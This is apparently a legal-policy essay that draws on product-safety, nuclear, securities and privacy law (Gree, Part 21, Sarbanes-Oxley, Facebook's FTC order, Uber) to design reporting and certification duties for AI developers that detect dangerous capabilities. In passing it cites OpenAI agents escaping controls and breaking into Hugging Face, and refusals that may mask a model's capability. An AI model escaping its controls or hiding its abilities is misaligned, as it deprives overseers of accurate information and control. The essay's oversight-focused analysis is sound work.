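The Consumer Product Safety Act requires manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers to report "immediately" once they have facts that reasonably support concluding that a product has a defect which could be a substantial hazard, or that the product poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. Arnold & Porter's *In Benchmark Product Safety Case, Corporate Executives Sentenced to Prison* (2025) explains that the Consumer Product Safety Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. A company that is unsure may investigate first, normally for no more than ten working days. A director, officer or agent who "knowingly and willfully authorizes, orders, or performs" a violation can go to prison for up to five years.

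The Gree companies admitted that they had reportable information by 19 September 2012 at the latest, so their report was 175 days late under the 24-hour rule. One could argue for an earlier date, because if the July video was enough to require an investigation, the usual ten working days ended around 9 August.

In November 2023 a jury convicted both men of failing to report and of conspiring to defraud the United States by obstructing the CPSC, but acquitted them of wire fraud. Prosecutors asked for ten years each, and the defence asked for probation. On 16 June 2025 Judge Dale Fischer sentenced Loh to 40 months and Chu to 38, with fines of $12,000 and $5,000. The fines were trivial compared with $6 million in bonuses, so the punishment was mainly the prison term. According to Cooley's *First-Ever Sentencing of Corporate Executives for Failure to Report* (2025), both men appealed to the Ninth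 Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

The length of the sentences depended heavily on financial loss. Because the men had deceived a federal agency, Fischer used the sentencing guideline for fraud, under which sentences rise with the victims' losses. The defence argued that the only victim was the CPSC, which had lost nothing. Fischer disagreed, because deceiving the agency had also harmed the consumers it protects, and she adopted a loss of between $9.5 million and $25 million. Executives who hid a threshold crossing that harmed nobody might cause no measurable loss, so a sentence calculated in the same way could be very short. A legislature that wanted a serious penalty for hiding a crossing would have to base it on something other than financial loss.

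### Who escaped punishment

The companies had already paid penalties. In 2016 Gree agreed to a $15.45 million civil penalty in a case where the CPSC also accused it of misleading agency staff. In 2021 the parent and its Hong Kong subsidiary entered a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors suspend charges while a company meets agreed conditions. Gree USA pleaded guilty and later received a $500,000 fine. The package totaled $91 million, more than twice the $39 million the companies took in from dehumidifiers during the delay.

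Loh's lawyer complained at the sentencing hearing that the Chinese executives who had pressed for delay had been treated too lightly. The prosecutor answered that it is practically impossible to prosecute people who live in China, according to Courthouse News' *California executives sent to prison for selling dangerous dehumidifiers* (2025). The complaint has some force, because the agreed facts show the parent company urging silence. Any personal duty for AI executives would have a similar limit. If the person who decides to stay silent lives beyond the reach of the courts, a national law may punish only the colleague who went along.

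### Was this the first such prosecution?

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Corporate Executives Sentenced in First-Ever Criminal Prosecution for Failure to Report* describes the case as the first of its kind, and both law firms agree. The claim seems right if read narrowly. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Indictment* (2019) charged the executives two years before the companies were charged.

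Broader versions of the claim are less reliable, because individuals had faced criminal charges over dangerous products before. Duvall, in *First-Ever Criminal Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act (CPSIA) Charges Brought*, describes a 2013 indictment over hazardous toys, though those defendants were accused of importing and trafficking the toys, not of failing to report. Hoehn-Saric (2023), in *Statement of Chair Alexander Hoehn-Saric on Verdicts in Gree Dehumidifier Case*, called the verdicts the first to hold individuals criminally accountable for failing in their legal obligations to the CPSC, which is a slightly broader claim than the Justice Department made.

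This took decades partly because the old offence was weak. Until 2008 it was a misdemeanour, and prosecutors could charge someone only if the CPSC had already notified that person of the violation. An executive who successfully hid a defect was unlikely to have received such a notice. In 2008 Congress removed the notice requirement and raised the maximum sentence to five years.

Individual prosecutions still look exceptional. In April 2026 a court fined Royal Sovereign, a New Jersey importer of air conditioners, $8 million for wilfully failing to report a fire hazard. The company pleaded guilty, but no officer did so alongside it. *Criminal Sentencing in Royal Sovereign Case Underscores Staggering Consequences* (2026) says that the company told the CPSC in 2010 that it knew of two fires, when it knew of at least 16. A woman died in a fire in 2016, and the recall came only in 2021. The fine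 and an earlier civil penalty of $16 million totalled more than $24 million, and the company closed permanently.

### Nuclear suppliers and their officers

Unlike consumer law, Section 206 of the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 places the duty to report directly on "any individual director, or responsible officer". It covers firms that build, own or operate licensed nuclear facilities, or supply components to them. A director or officer who obtains information reasonably indicating a defect that could create a substantial safety hazard must immediately notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), unless they actually know that the NRC has been adequately informed.

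An officer who "knowingly and consciously" fails to notify faces a civil penalty, which can now exceed $300,000 a day for each violation. The duty applies even if the officer did not cause the defect. She may delegate the task of sending the notice, but she remains responsible for reporting.

The NRC's rules in Part 21 of its regulations set out how the information is to reach her:

1. The firm evaluates any deviation, meaning a departure from the technical requirements in a purchase document, within 60 days of discovering it. If it cannot finish in time, it sends the NRC an interim report by the same deadline.
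2. If the evaluation finds a reportable defect, the firm tells a director or responsible officer within five working days.
3. The officer or a delegate notifies the NRC within two days of receiving the information and follows up in writing within 30 days.

A supplier that lacks the expertise to evaluate a deviation must tell its customers within five working days, so that they can evaluate it. A similar rule would help an AI developer that has a worrying biology result but no biologists able to interpret it. The developer could pass the result to a government laboratory.

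A wilful violation of Part 21 can also be a crime under the Atomic Energy Act. Penalties against individuals under Section 206 seem to be extremely rare, and no case of the NRC fining a director or officer under it is widely known. The NRC has not been quick to punish companies either. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, it proposed a $100,000 penalty against Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's maker. One of the firm's engineers had warned colleagues a year earlier that operators might shut off emergency cooling too soon, as they did in the accident. In 2011 the NRC's inspector general found that companies that run reactors were confused about when to report, and that the agency had imposed no civil penalties on them for Part 21 reporting failures in at least eight years.

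The duty appears to have some effect, since suppliers and operators send in Part 21 notices every year. A named officer with a two-day deadline may comply without anyone being fined. But with so few penalties, it is hard to tell how much of that compliance comes from personal liability and how much from inspections and the fear of losing customers.

### DuPont, where only the company paid

DuPont used PFOA, a long-lasting synthetic chemical, to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. In 2004 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused the company of withholding information about the chemical for more than twenty years. The EPA said that by 1981 the company had evidence that PFOA could pass from a pregnant worker to her foetus. DuPont later found the chemical in local drinking water. The EPA learned much of this from a lawyer who was suing DuPont on behalf of local residents and had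 obtained its internal documents.

The Toxic Substances Control Act requires anyone who makes, processes or distributes a chemical to tell the EPA immediately if they obtain information that reasonably supports the conclusion that it presents a substantial risk of injury. When the EPA accused DuPont of breaking this duty, the company argued that it had not, because finding a chemical in blood did not show that it caused harm. The case settled in December 2005 without a ruling on that argument. DuPont did not admit liability, but it paid a $10.25 million penalty and agreed to spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. The EPA called the penalty the largest administrative one it had ever obtained, but the $16.5 million total was about three days of DuPont's profit that year.

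No executive paid anything, although the Act applies to "any person" and at that time allowed up to a year in prison for knowing or wilful violations. A federal grand jury investigated, but the Justice Department ended the inquiry in 2007 without charges. The passage of time may explain this as well as anything. Over two decades, many managers each saw part of the evidence, and those who had handled the 1981 findings could say it was still uncertain what the results meant. At Gree, by contrast, two men had all the facts within eight weeks. AI developers release models every few months, which should keep the group of people who knew about a result small, but only if the law requires a record of who received it.

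### What starts the clock

The three laws have almost the same trigger, but the small differences matter.

| Law | Information that triggers the duty | Time allowed | Whether ignorance helps | Most severe penalty for an individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer Product Safety Act | Information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a defect "could create" a substantial hazard | 24 hours, after an investigation of normally up to 10 working days | Careless ignorance does not prevent a civil penalty, but it is a defence to the crime | Five years in prison |
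| Section 206 and Part 21 | Information "reasonably indicating" a defect that "could create" a substantial safety hazard | 60 days to evaluate, 5 working days to tell an officer, 2 days to notify | It protects the officer, but the firm must have evaluation procedures | Criminal prosecution for a wilful violation of Part 21; Section 206 itself allows only a civil penalty |
| Toxic Substances Control Act | Information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a chemical "presents" a substantial risk | 30 days under EPA guidance | It protects those who never received the information | 15 years in prison if the offender knew that the violation put someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury; otherwise one year |

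None of these laws requires proof before the duty to report applies. "Reasonably indicating" seems to set the lowest threshold for reporting, because information can indicate a defect well before it supports a firm conclusion.

DuPont's defence depended on the word "presents". A company can have worrying evidence about a chemical and still deny that the chemical presents a substantial risk, but it is harder to deny that a defect "could create" one. *Substantial product hazards* (U.S. Code) also makes the number of products sold and the severity of the risk part of the test, so a rare fault can be reportable if it is dangerous enough. In *United States of America v. Spectrum Brands, Inc* (Conley, 2016), a company was liable after consumers sent about 1,600 reports of coffee-pot handles breaking. Repeated warnings can therefore substitute for a formal test. By that reasoning, eighty escapes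 from a developer's controls would be reportable even if no single escape were.

All three laws share a weakness in the word "obtains". Someone who never obtains the information has nothing to report.

### Choosing not to know

The Hong Kong manager who advised against an outside test also explained what it would show, which revealed a reason for avoiding it. Criminal courts treat this kind of deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that borrowed the rule from criminal law, the Supreme Court held that the defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it.

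An executive who cancelled a hacking test because "it will put us over High" would probably meet both requirements. One who approved a weak test because a launch was near and staff were busy would probably not, even if the outcome was the same, because nobody could show that she believed the model had crossed the threshold. A law that punished only those who knowingly failed to report would leave her better off than a rival who tested thoroughly and then hesitated to report the result.

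For civil penalties, consumer law closes part of this gap by treating a company as knowing what it would have known if it had taken reasonable care. Part 21 addresses the gap more directly by requiring firms to evaluate deviations, so a firm that ignores one has broken the rules whatever the evaluation would have found. A firm may still prefer a small penalty for not evaluating to the consequences of a bad result, so the penalty for skipping an evaluation should be close to the penalty for hiding one.

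A duty to evaluate warning signs works only if firms look for them. Separate quality-assurance rules require nuclear firms to inspect and test components, which reveals many deviations. If an AI law only copied Part 21, a developer could comply by running no tests, because it would then have nothing to evaluate. The law would also have to require tests at fixed stages, for example before staff use a model widely and again before release.

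Part 21's 60-day period starts at discovery, which the NRC defines as the moment a firm completes the document that first identifies the deviation. A firm can therefore delay the start by taking longer to write the document. For AI, it would be safer to start the period when a test finishes running, since the computer records that time.

Sixty days also looks too long. If OpenAI's 60 days had started on 26 May 2026, by which time its agents had found a way onto the internet, an interim report would have been due on 25 July, four days after the company told the public about the Hugging Face incident. A deadline of ten working days from the 27 June alert would have expired at about the time the agents broke in.

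### When the report is also a confession

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from having to give evidence against themselves in a criminal case. Companies don't have this protection, so a duty to report raises no Fifth Amendment problem if it falls only on the developer, though it might if it falls on a named officer.

In *Marchetti v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court held that a man could refuse to register as a gambler for tax purposes because registration was aimed at people the authorities already suspected of crime. In *California v. Byers* (1971), it upheld a law requiring drivers to stop after an accident and identify themselves. Four of the five justices in the majority stressed that the law regulated the public at large and that driving is lawful. Training AI models is lawful too, so a duty to report crossing a capability threshold looks more like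 the rule for drivers. The comparison is imperfect because a driver gives only a name and address, while an officer would describe what her company had done.

A prompt report should seldom lead to anyone's conviction, since building a model that crosses a threshold is not a crime. The risk of self-incrimination arises when the report is late. Suppose an officer discovers that her team has withheld a result for two months, partly because she told them to wait. An honest report would reveal her offence, while silence may keep it hidden. The Gree executives faced a similar choice in March 2013. A full report would have shown that they had known about the defects since the previous September, and they filed one that omitted the defects.

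Some statutes deal with this by limiting how prosecutors may use a report. Under the Clean Water Act, the person in charge of a ship or plant must report an oil spill at once, and failing to do so is a crime. But prosecutors cannot use the notification against that person in a criminal case, except one for perjury or making a false statement. The federal law on hazardous spills also bars them from using evidence that investigators find by following up the notification. Under both laws, prosecutors can still use evidence from independent sources.

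Consumer law offers much less protection. Congress barred the use of a report as the basis for prosecution only if the report is that a product breaks a safety rule and the offence falls under a separate law on hazardous substances. That would not have helped Loh or Chu. However, a company may deny in its report that the product is defective, which makes it easier for a cautious lawyer to approve reporting. Section 206 does not limit how reports can be used, even though a wilful violation of Part 21 can lead to prosecution.

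The spill laws seem the better model for AI. A law that protected the individual who sends the notice, but not the company or false statements, would give an officer who had missed the deadline a reason to come forward. Prosecutors would lose some cases, though, since a guilty executive could rush in a report when she expected a whistleblower to expose her. A legislature could limit this by withdrawing the protection once the regulator had opened an inquiry.

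### An illustrative trigger for a capability threshold

The following wording adapts Section 206 and Part 21. It is an illustration, not a proposal that any legislature has considered.

> A director or responsible officer who obtains information reasonably indicating that a model has reached a capability threshold in the developer's published framework must notify the designated office within two days, unless they know that the office already has that information. The developer must test each model at the stages set by the office. It must evaluate any score at or above a declared cut-off, and any other sign of comparable ability, within ten working days. If it cannot reach a conclusion in that time, it must send the office the results it has.

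GPT-6 Astra's result on the biology test of laboratory know-how is a good test case. The model scored 63.33% against a cut-off of 80%, or 90% with its refusals counted as correct. A rule based only on the raw score would miss this result. Under the wording above, the refusals would count as a sign of comparable ability, because OpenAI knew they might hide what the model could do. The ten working days would start when the test finished.

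Suppose the developer then repeats the test on a version of the model that does not refuse. If that version scores 88%, the information reasonably indicates a crossing, and an officer who receives it has two days to notify the office. If it scores 70%, the developer can record its reasons and send nothing. That decision could turn out to be wrong, but the officer would have complied with the law. If the experts still disagree on the tenth day, the developer sends both scores and explains the dispute.

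A prosecutor would need the scores, the date and evidence that the officer had received them, but would not have to prove that Astra could help someone make a weapon. The Gree prosecutors could similarly show that the laboratory's report reached Loh on 6 November 2012. Cancelling the second test to avoid seeing 88% would not protect the officer, because the unresolved result would still be due at the office on the tenth day.

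The office would probably receive many notices about models that turned out to be harmless, so it would need staff to sort them. It would also need the power to reject a developer's declared cut-off. If OpenAI had declared 95% instead of 80%, even Astra's adjusted score would have fallen short, and the company's lawyers could have argued that 90% was not a sign of comparable ability.

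## Signed certifications: company accounts and Facebook's privacy order

The duty to report a dangerous product or component begins when someone learns a worrying fact, whereas a certification is due on a fixed date, whether or not anyone has brought the responsible officer bad news. That officer signs a statement, in her own name, that a report is accurate or that the company has followed a rule. Congress required this for company accounts in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the collapse of Enron and WorldCom, whose chiefs denied knowing about the frauds. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, negotiated a similar requirement for Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive.

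### What the officers sign

Two sections of the Act require signatures from the chief executive and the finance chief of any company that files regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Under Section 302, these officers must certify that they have reviewed each annual and quarterly report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no false or misleading statement of a material fact and presents the company's finances fairly. A fact is material if it would matter to a reasonable investor.

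The rest of Section 302 concerns internal controls, the routine checks that keep accounts accurate, such as a rule that the employee who approves a payment may not also record it. The officers attest that they are responsible for these controls, designed them so that material information reaches the officers, and evaluated them within the 90 days before the report. They must also tell the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in the controls, and about "any fraud, whether or not material" by managers or by staff with a significant role in them. A chief executive with no system for receiving material information therefore can't truthfully sign, even if every figure in the accounts is right.

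Section 906 is shorter and carries criminal penalties. The same two officers certify that the report "fully complies" with the securities reporting rules and fairly presents the company's finances. FindLaw's *18 U.S.C. § 1350* lists two levels of offence. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it falls short faces up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. If she does so wilfully, the maximums are 20 years and $5 million. The Act does not define the difference, but in criminal law wilfulness generally means that she also knew signing was unlawful.

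Business Crimes Bulletin (2002) pointed out that "fully complies" has no materiality limit, so a trivial error could in theory make the certificate false, though it doubted that courts would accept this. Biden (2003), in *Interpretation of Title IX of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, H.R. 3763*, gave the Senate a letter in which the Justice Department agreed that it could also prosecute executives who filed no certificate.

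Section 906 added less criminal exposure than its penalties suggest. Anyone who knowingly and wilfully filed a false report could already get ten years in prison (Washington Legal Foundation, 2004). Section 906 mainly changed the law by requiring two named people to make the statement themselves.

### How lower managers vouch for the figures

The chief executive of a company with a hundred subsidiaries cannot check every invoice, so many companies collect sub-certifications. A factory manager signs a statement to her division's finance head, who signs one to the corporate controller, who signs one to the two officers. Each person vouches for the figures they can see and lists any exceptions. The Act does not require this chain, but it is a natural way to make sure that material information reaches the officers.

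The AI manager imagined earlier thought a test was unreliable and filed away a result above every cut-off. A sub-certification would have forced him either to list that result as an exception or to sign a false statement. It might also have protected the chief executive, who could have produced his signature as evidence that she had asked. Section 906 covers only the two top officers, so prosecutors would need another offence, such as conspiracy or aiding the fraud, to charge a lower-level manager.

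### Richard Scrushy's acquittal

Richard Scrushy founded HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals that overstated its earnings by $2.7 billion. He was the first chief executive charged under the Act. According to CBS News' *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Acquitted*, many people considered the case against him among the strongest of its time. Fifteen former executives had pleaded guilty, and five former finance chiefs testified against him (PBS, *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Richard Scrushy found not guilty on all 36 charges*).

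Prosecutors first charged Scrushy with 85 counts, and a new indictment in 2004 cut them to 58. The Seattle Times' *Timeline of case against former HealthSouth CEO Scrushy* (2005) records that the defence rested without calling him to testify. His lawyers blamed subordinates, including all five finance chiefs, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Former HealthSouth chief executive acquitted on all counts in fraud case*. The jury acquitted him on the remaining 36 counts in June 2005, after 21 days of deliberation.

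Nobody disputed that HealthSouth's accounts were false. But to convict Scrushy of false certification, prosecutors had to prove that he knew they were false. His signature showed that he had vouched for the accounts, but not what anyone had told him about them. Many of the prosecutors' main witnesses had admitted to fraud themselves and could hope for lighter sentences.

A civil court reached a different result in 2009, when an Alabama judge, hearing a shareholders' suit without a jury, found that Scrushy had known about the fraud and taken part in it, and ordered him to pay almost $2.9 billion. The shareholders only had to show that his involvement was more likely than not. A law on AI certifications would probably be easier to enforce if it included a civil penalty alongside any criminal one.

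The certificates did affect Weston Smith, who was HealthSouth's finance chief in August 2002, when the first ones fell due. By his own account, he at first refused to sign, then let colleagues persuade him, and went to the authorities the following March. He pleaded guilty that month to charges that included breaking the certification rules. The requirement may therefore have helped to expose the fraud, even though it did not lead to the chief executive's conviction.

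### How often prosecutors use Section 906

No official count of Section 906 convictions seems to exist, but they are uncommon, partly because prosecutors usually have a fraud charge as well. After the Scrushy verdict, *The New York Sun*'s "Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected" observed that in a case like that of Bernard Ebbers, WorldCom's convicted chief, a certification charge would probably have meant "just one more guilty count".

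In 2017 a jury convicted Brian Block, former finance chief of the property company American Realty Capital Properties, of false certification and securities fraud, and he received 18 months in prison. The SEC also brings civil cases. Compliance Week's *SEC brings new actions for certification violations* describes little-noticed actions against the top executives of two small companies.

Some who want stronger enforcement would lower the state-of-mind requirement. *Executive Certification Requirements in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, a law review comment, argued for criminalising reckless certification. Prosecutors could then convict an officer who signed despite obvious signs that the accounts might be wrong, without proving that she knew they were.

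### Whether certification changed reporting

The best natural experiment on certification came just before the Act. In June 2002 the SEC ordered the top executives of about 950 large companies to swear that their latest accounts were accurate, most of them by 14 August. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) compared companies that certified on time with those that did not. It found no significant effect on share prices or trading, apparently because investors already knew which accounts to distrust.

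Hirtle (2006), in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, looked only at the 42 bank holding companies covered by the order. Their shares rose by roughly 0.3 to 0.6 per cent more than expected around certification. Outsiders find it hard to judge a bank's loans, so they may have learned more from a signature there than at other companies. If so, this is encouraging for certification by AI developers, since outsiders know even less about an unreleased model than about a loan book.

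Both studies measured what investors thought of the signatures. *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) examined company behaviour from 1987 to 2005. It estimated that companies' use of accounting judgements to make their profits look better grew until 2002 and then fell significantly. But companies increasingly met their profit targets by changing how they ran the business, for example by cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. The study cannot isolate the effect of the signature, because the same Act also tightened the oversight of auditors and the scandals had frightened companies.

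AI developers might respond similarly. If executives had to certify test scores, a developer might stop leaving out bad results and instead choose prompts that produce lower scores.

### Zuckerberg's quarterly signature

In 2012 Facebook agreed to an FTC order that forbade it to mislead users about their privacy. In 2018 news broke that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested data from millions of users, and the FTC concluded that Facebook had broken the order in several ways. Facebook agreed in July 2019 to pay $5 billion and accept a stricter order, which took effect in April 2020.

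The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) requires Zuckerberg and the company's designated compliance officers to sign a certificate within 45 days of the end of each quarter. It states that Facebook has a privacy programme that complies with the order "in all material respects", and that the company has corrected or disclosed to the FTC any material non-compliance it is aware of. They sign a second certificate each year covering the whole order. These duties began only after the order's first anniversary so, on a plain reading, the first certificates were not due until November 2021, more than two years after the settlement.

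Three of the five commissioners supported the settlement. Simons, Phillips and Wilson (2019) wrote in *Statement of Chairman Joe Simons* that a false certificate would expose Zuckerberg to civil and criminal penalties, and that reports to him, the board and an outside assessor would make it much harder for him to "claim plausible deniability". James Kohm, an FTC official quoted by WGBH (2019), said there was no way Zuckerberg could "bury his head in the sand".

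The order puts Zuckerberg at less personal risk than those descriptions suggest. He signs on behalf of Facebook and "solely in his official capacity". He may rely on his own knowledge, on sub-certifications from staff who run the programme, and on summaries of its quarterly reviews and of material issues in its incident reports. If he unknowingly relies on a manager's false sub-certification, he has not lied. The criminal exposure comes from an older law, cited by the majority, against knowingly and wilfully making false statements to the federal government. The order adds the requirement that he make a written statement four times a year.

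Chopra (2019), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, called the certifications laudable but limited. Zuckerberg would certify that staff had completed the required procedures, but the order let Facebook decide how much privacy users should have. Chopra compared this to telling carmakers to document the pros and cons of seatbelts instead of fitting them. He also objected that the settlement released Facebook's officers from liability for past breaches, although the majority had cited no sworn testimony from Zuckerberg. In his view, officers already had to take all reasonable steps to comply with the 2012 order, so a charge might have been possible without any certificate.

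### What enforcement followed

In May 2023 the FTC accused Meta, formerly Facebook, of repeatedly breaking its privacy promises. The agency said the outside assessor had found gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme. Meta says the allegations have no merit. The FTC did not seek a penalty from Zuckerberg, and no charge of false certification against him has become public. An accusation against Meta does not prove he signed anything false, because he may have relied honestly on his staff or the company may have disclosed the problems.

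The FTC proposed rewriting the order to ban Meta from making money from children's data and to freeze new products until the assessor had approved the privacy programme. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, asked why the agency had not gone to court to have Meta held in contempt. He said the idea that "when someone violates the order, rewrite the order" seemed foreign to him (PYMNTS's *Meta Protests FTC Plan to Update Privacy Settlement*). Meta argued that only a court could make such changes. A judge ruled against the company in 2023, but an appeal court revived its challenge in May 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Court Revives Facebook Challenge to FTC Settlement Revision* (2025). Mathur-Ashton (2026) reports in *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* that the two sides were still arguing about jurisdiction on 12 November 2026.

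The largest award came from New Mexico, where a jury found in September 2026 that Meta had wilfully lied on 26 occasions about data privacy and other matters, including its investigation of app developers after Cambridge Analytica. A judge then ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, according to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*. The award is five times the FTC's penalty and, like that penalty, was imposed on the company.

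### Does a signature remove the defence of ignorance?

An officer accused of knowingly signing a false statement can still answer that she believed it. Certification did not remove that defence in Scrushy's case, and the Facebook order leaves it largely intact. To weaken it, a law has to make the officer attest to something she can check for herself. Section 302 does this by having officers vouch for the system that brings them information, so an officer who never built one can hardly say that nobody told her the statement was false.

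A certification requirement can also reach companies that keep quiet about a crossing, which SB 53's ban on misleading statements may not do. If a company's chief executive had to certify its test results every quarter, she would have to disclose the crossing, sign a false statement or miss the deadline. The regulator would notice a missed deadline without a whistleblower.

Chopra's objection about paperwork is strong where the aim is to change how a company behaves, because Facebook could document a privacy risk thoroughly and then take it. The objection is weaker against a duty to disclose, which is mainly meant to get accurate information to the right people. The danger for AI is that every developer certifies each quarter that it has followed its framework "in all material respects" and nobody learns anything about a model.

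### An outline of an AI certification

A useful certificate would therefore contain results as well as assurances. No legislature has proposed the outline below in this form. Under it, the chief executive and the head of safety would each sign a certificate for every model above a set size, every quarter and again before a release or wide internal use.

1. **Tests.** The developer ran every test its framework requires on the most capable version it has, and lists any test it skipped, shortened or could not run.
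2. **Results.** For each capability threshold, the certificate gives the scores, the cut-offs, the dates and any adjustment, and states whether the model has reached the threshold, has not reached it, or may have.
3. **Disagreement.** Any evaluator or adviser who disputes a conclusion has had the chance to attach a statement in his or her own words.
4. **Gaps.** The developer names every condition in its framework for which it has no reliable test.
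5. **Safeguards.** Each safeguard promised at the levels reached is in place, or the certificate lists it as missing.
6. **Reporting line.** The officers have a procedure that brings them every result above a cut-off within a fixed number of days, have tested it since the last certificate, and attach sub-certifications from the heads of the evaluation teams.

The item on disagreement would be the most unusual, since Sarbanes-Oxley requires no such statement from a dissenting accountant. But experts dispute capability results often enough that reporting only the conclusion could mislead. Including the disagreement would also protect the chief executive, who would have to certify only that she had reported it, not that the contested judgement was correct. Evaluators might hesitate to dissent under their own names, so the version sent to the regulator could be confidential.

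For GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, the fourth item would have required OpenAI to name long-range autonomy as a condition it could not measure well, and the fifth would have required it to say whether the disputed safeguards against misalignment were in place. OpenAI could have replied that the safeguards did not apply, and a certificate would not have settled what the framework's table meant. But two officers would have had to adopt that reading in writing before the release, and the regulator could have challenged it then.

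Quarterly certificates would be too slow for emergencies. OpenAI's security tool raised its alert on 27 June 2026, three days before the end of a quarter. If certificates were due 45 days after the quarter ended, as under Facebook's order, the one covering that alert would have been due on 14 August, a month after the agents broke into Hugging Face. Quarterly certification would therefore have to supplement a duty to give prompt notice.

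The wording would also need a materiality limit, or officers would refuse to sign for fear of trivial errors. "To my knowledge, after reasonable inquiry" would be better than "to my knowledge" alone, because an officer who made no inquiry could not truthfully sign it. A knowingly false certificate could be a crime, as in an early draft of SB 1047 that relied on perjury law, while a careless one could bring a civil penalty.

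### Standards and auditors

An executive who certifies an American company's accounts measures them against a published standard, generally accepted accounting principles, which an independent board writes. States license accountants, and a public body created by the 2002 Act inspects the firms that audit listed companies. Chopra pointed out in a footnote that Zuckerberg's certificate, unlike a Sarbanes-Oxley one, had no measurable benchmark behind it.

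Capability tests mostly lack this support. No common rule specifies how to score a refusal, so OpenAI had to choose its own method for GPT-6 Astra. Evaluators have no equivalent of an accountant's licence, and they often depend on the developer for access. Accountants also have to make judgements, such as how many of a bank's loans will go bad, but they have long-established rules for making and disclosing those estimates.

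Auditors also miss wrongdoing. PricewaterhouseCoopers was assessing Facebook's privacy programme while Facebook was breaking the 2012 order, and HealthSouth had an outside auditor throughout its fraud.

The rules available in 2026 partly close the gap by bringing in outside evaluators, but they don't give those evaluators a shared standard for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it uses outside evaluators, but legislators removed an earlier provision for independent audits starting in 2030. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice commit to outside evaluation of their riskiest models, with exceptions. The external auditor in the White House accord is voluntary.

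Legislators could pass an audit law before that standard exists. An auditor could already check that the developer ran the tests it listed, that the scores match the computer logs, and that nobody removed a dissenting statement. The law could start with those checks and add scientific ones as methods improve. It should also adopt the Facebook order's rule that the outside assessor may not base any finding primarily on assertions by the company's management.

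## Data breaches: the security chiefs of Uber and SolarWinds

In October 2022 a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of two felonies for hiding a data breach from the FTC. His contracts and instructions to staff showed what he knew, which made the prosecutors' task easier than in the HealthSouth case, where a jury was not convinced that the founder knew his accounts were false. A year after Sullivan's conviction, the SEC sued Timothy Brown, security chief of SolarWinds, over public claims about the company's defences, but the case never reached trial.

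### The second breach at Uber

In 2014 a hacker found a login key in code on a public website and used it to download records on about 50,000 Uber drivers. The FTC opened an investigation and in May 2015 sent Uber a formal demand for details of any other unauthorised access to personal information. Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor of computer crime, had joined Uber the month before. He supervised the company's answers and testified to the FTC under oath on 4 November 2016.

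Ten days later, new hackers emailed Sullivan. They had found keys in Uber's code again, and had taken about 57 million user records and 600,000 driver's licence numbers. According to *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Convicted Of Federal Charges*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, Sullivan told a subordinate that they "can't let this get out", and that people outside the security team should hear that "this investigation does not exist".

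Uber paid the hackers $100,000 in bitcoin through its bug bounty programme, which rewards outside researchers for reporting flaws. In return, the hackers signed confidentiality agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. Sullivan told Travis Kalanick, then chief executive, about the agreements but kept the breach from Uber's general counsel. According to *USA v. Sullivan* (McKeown, 2025), he also approved new statements to the FTC that Uber's data was encrypted, although the breach had shown that some of it was not.

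In autumn 2017 Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, asked what had happened, and Sullivan told him that the hackers had downloaded nothing. Khosrowshahi discovered the truth, fired Sullivan and disclosed the breach that November, after a year of silence. Prosecutors said that the hackers broke into another company, Lynda.com, after the cover-up.

Prosecutors asked for 15 months in prison, but Judge William Orrick sentenced Sullivan to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. Orrick also ordered 200 hours of community service, according to Axios' *Ex-Uber security chief gets probation for concealing 2016 data breach* (2023). The Ninth Circuit upheld both convictions in March 2025. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal, according to its *Order List* (2026) of 29 June.

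### What made the silence criminal

Sullivan's first conviction was for obstructing a federal proceeding. Prosecutors had to prove that an agency had a proceeding pending, that he knew about it, and that he intentionally and corruptly tried to impede it. He argued that the jury should also have had to find that he personally had a duty to tell the FTC about the breach.

Uber had a duty to answer the FTC's questions, and federal law treats a person who wilfully causes an offence as if he had committed it himself. In McKeown's view, no reasonable jury could have found that Sullivan hid the breach to influence the FTC without also finding that he had made Uber break its duty. She therefore left open whether silence by someone with no duty to disclose can be obstruction.

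By this reasoning, if Congress made it a crime for a developer to hide a threshold crossing, prosecutors could charge an executive who wilfully caused the concealment, even if the statute did not mention executives. They would need a separate offence, like the one in food law, only for executives who were careless.

Sullivan's appeal to the Supreme Court concerned the link between his conduct and the FTC's inquiry. The Justice Department agreed that the offence requires such a link, but said his case did not raise the issue (MLex, *US DOJ opposes high court review of Uber security officer's conviction*, 2026). An AI executive who hid a result when no federal agency had opened a proceeding would therefore have a good defence. California's subpoena to OpenAI would not weaken that defence, because the offence covers only obstruction of federal proceedings.

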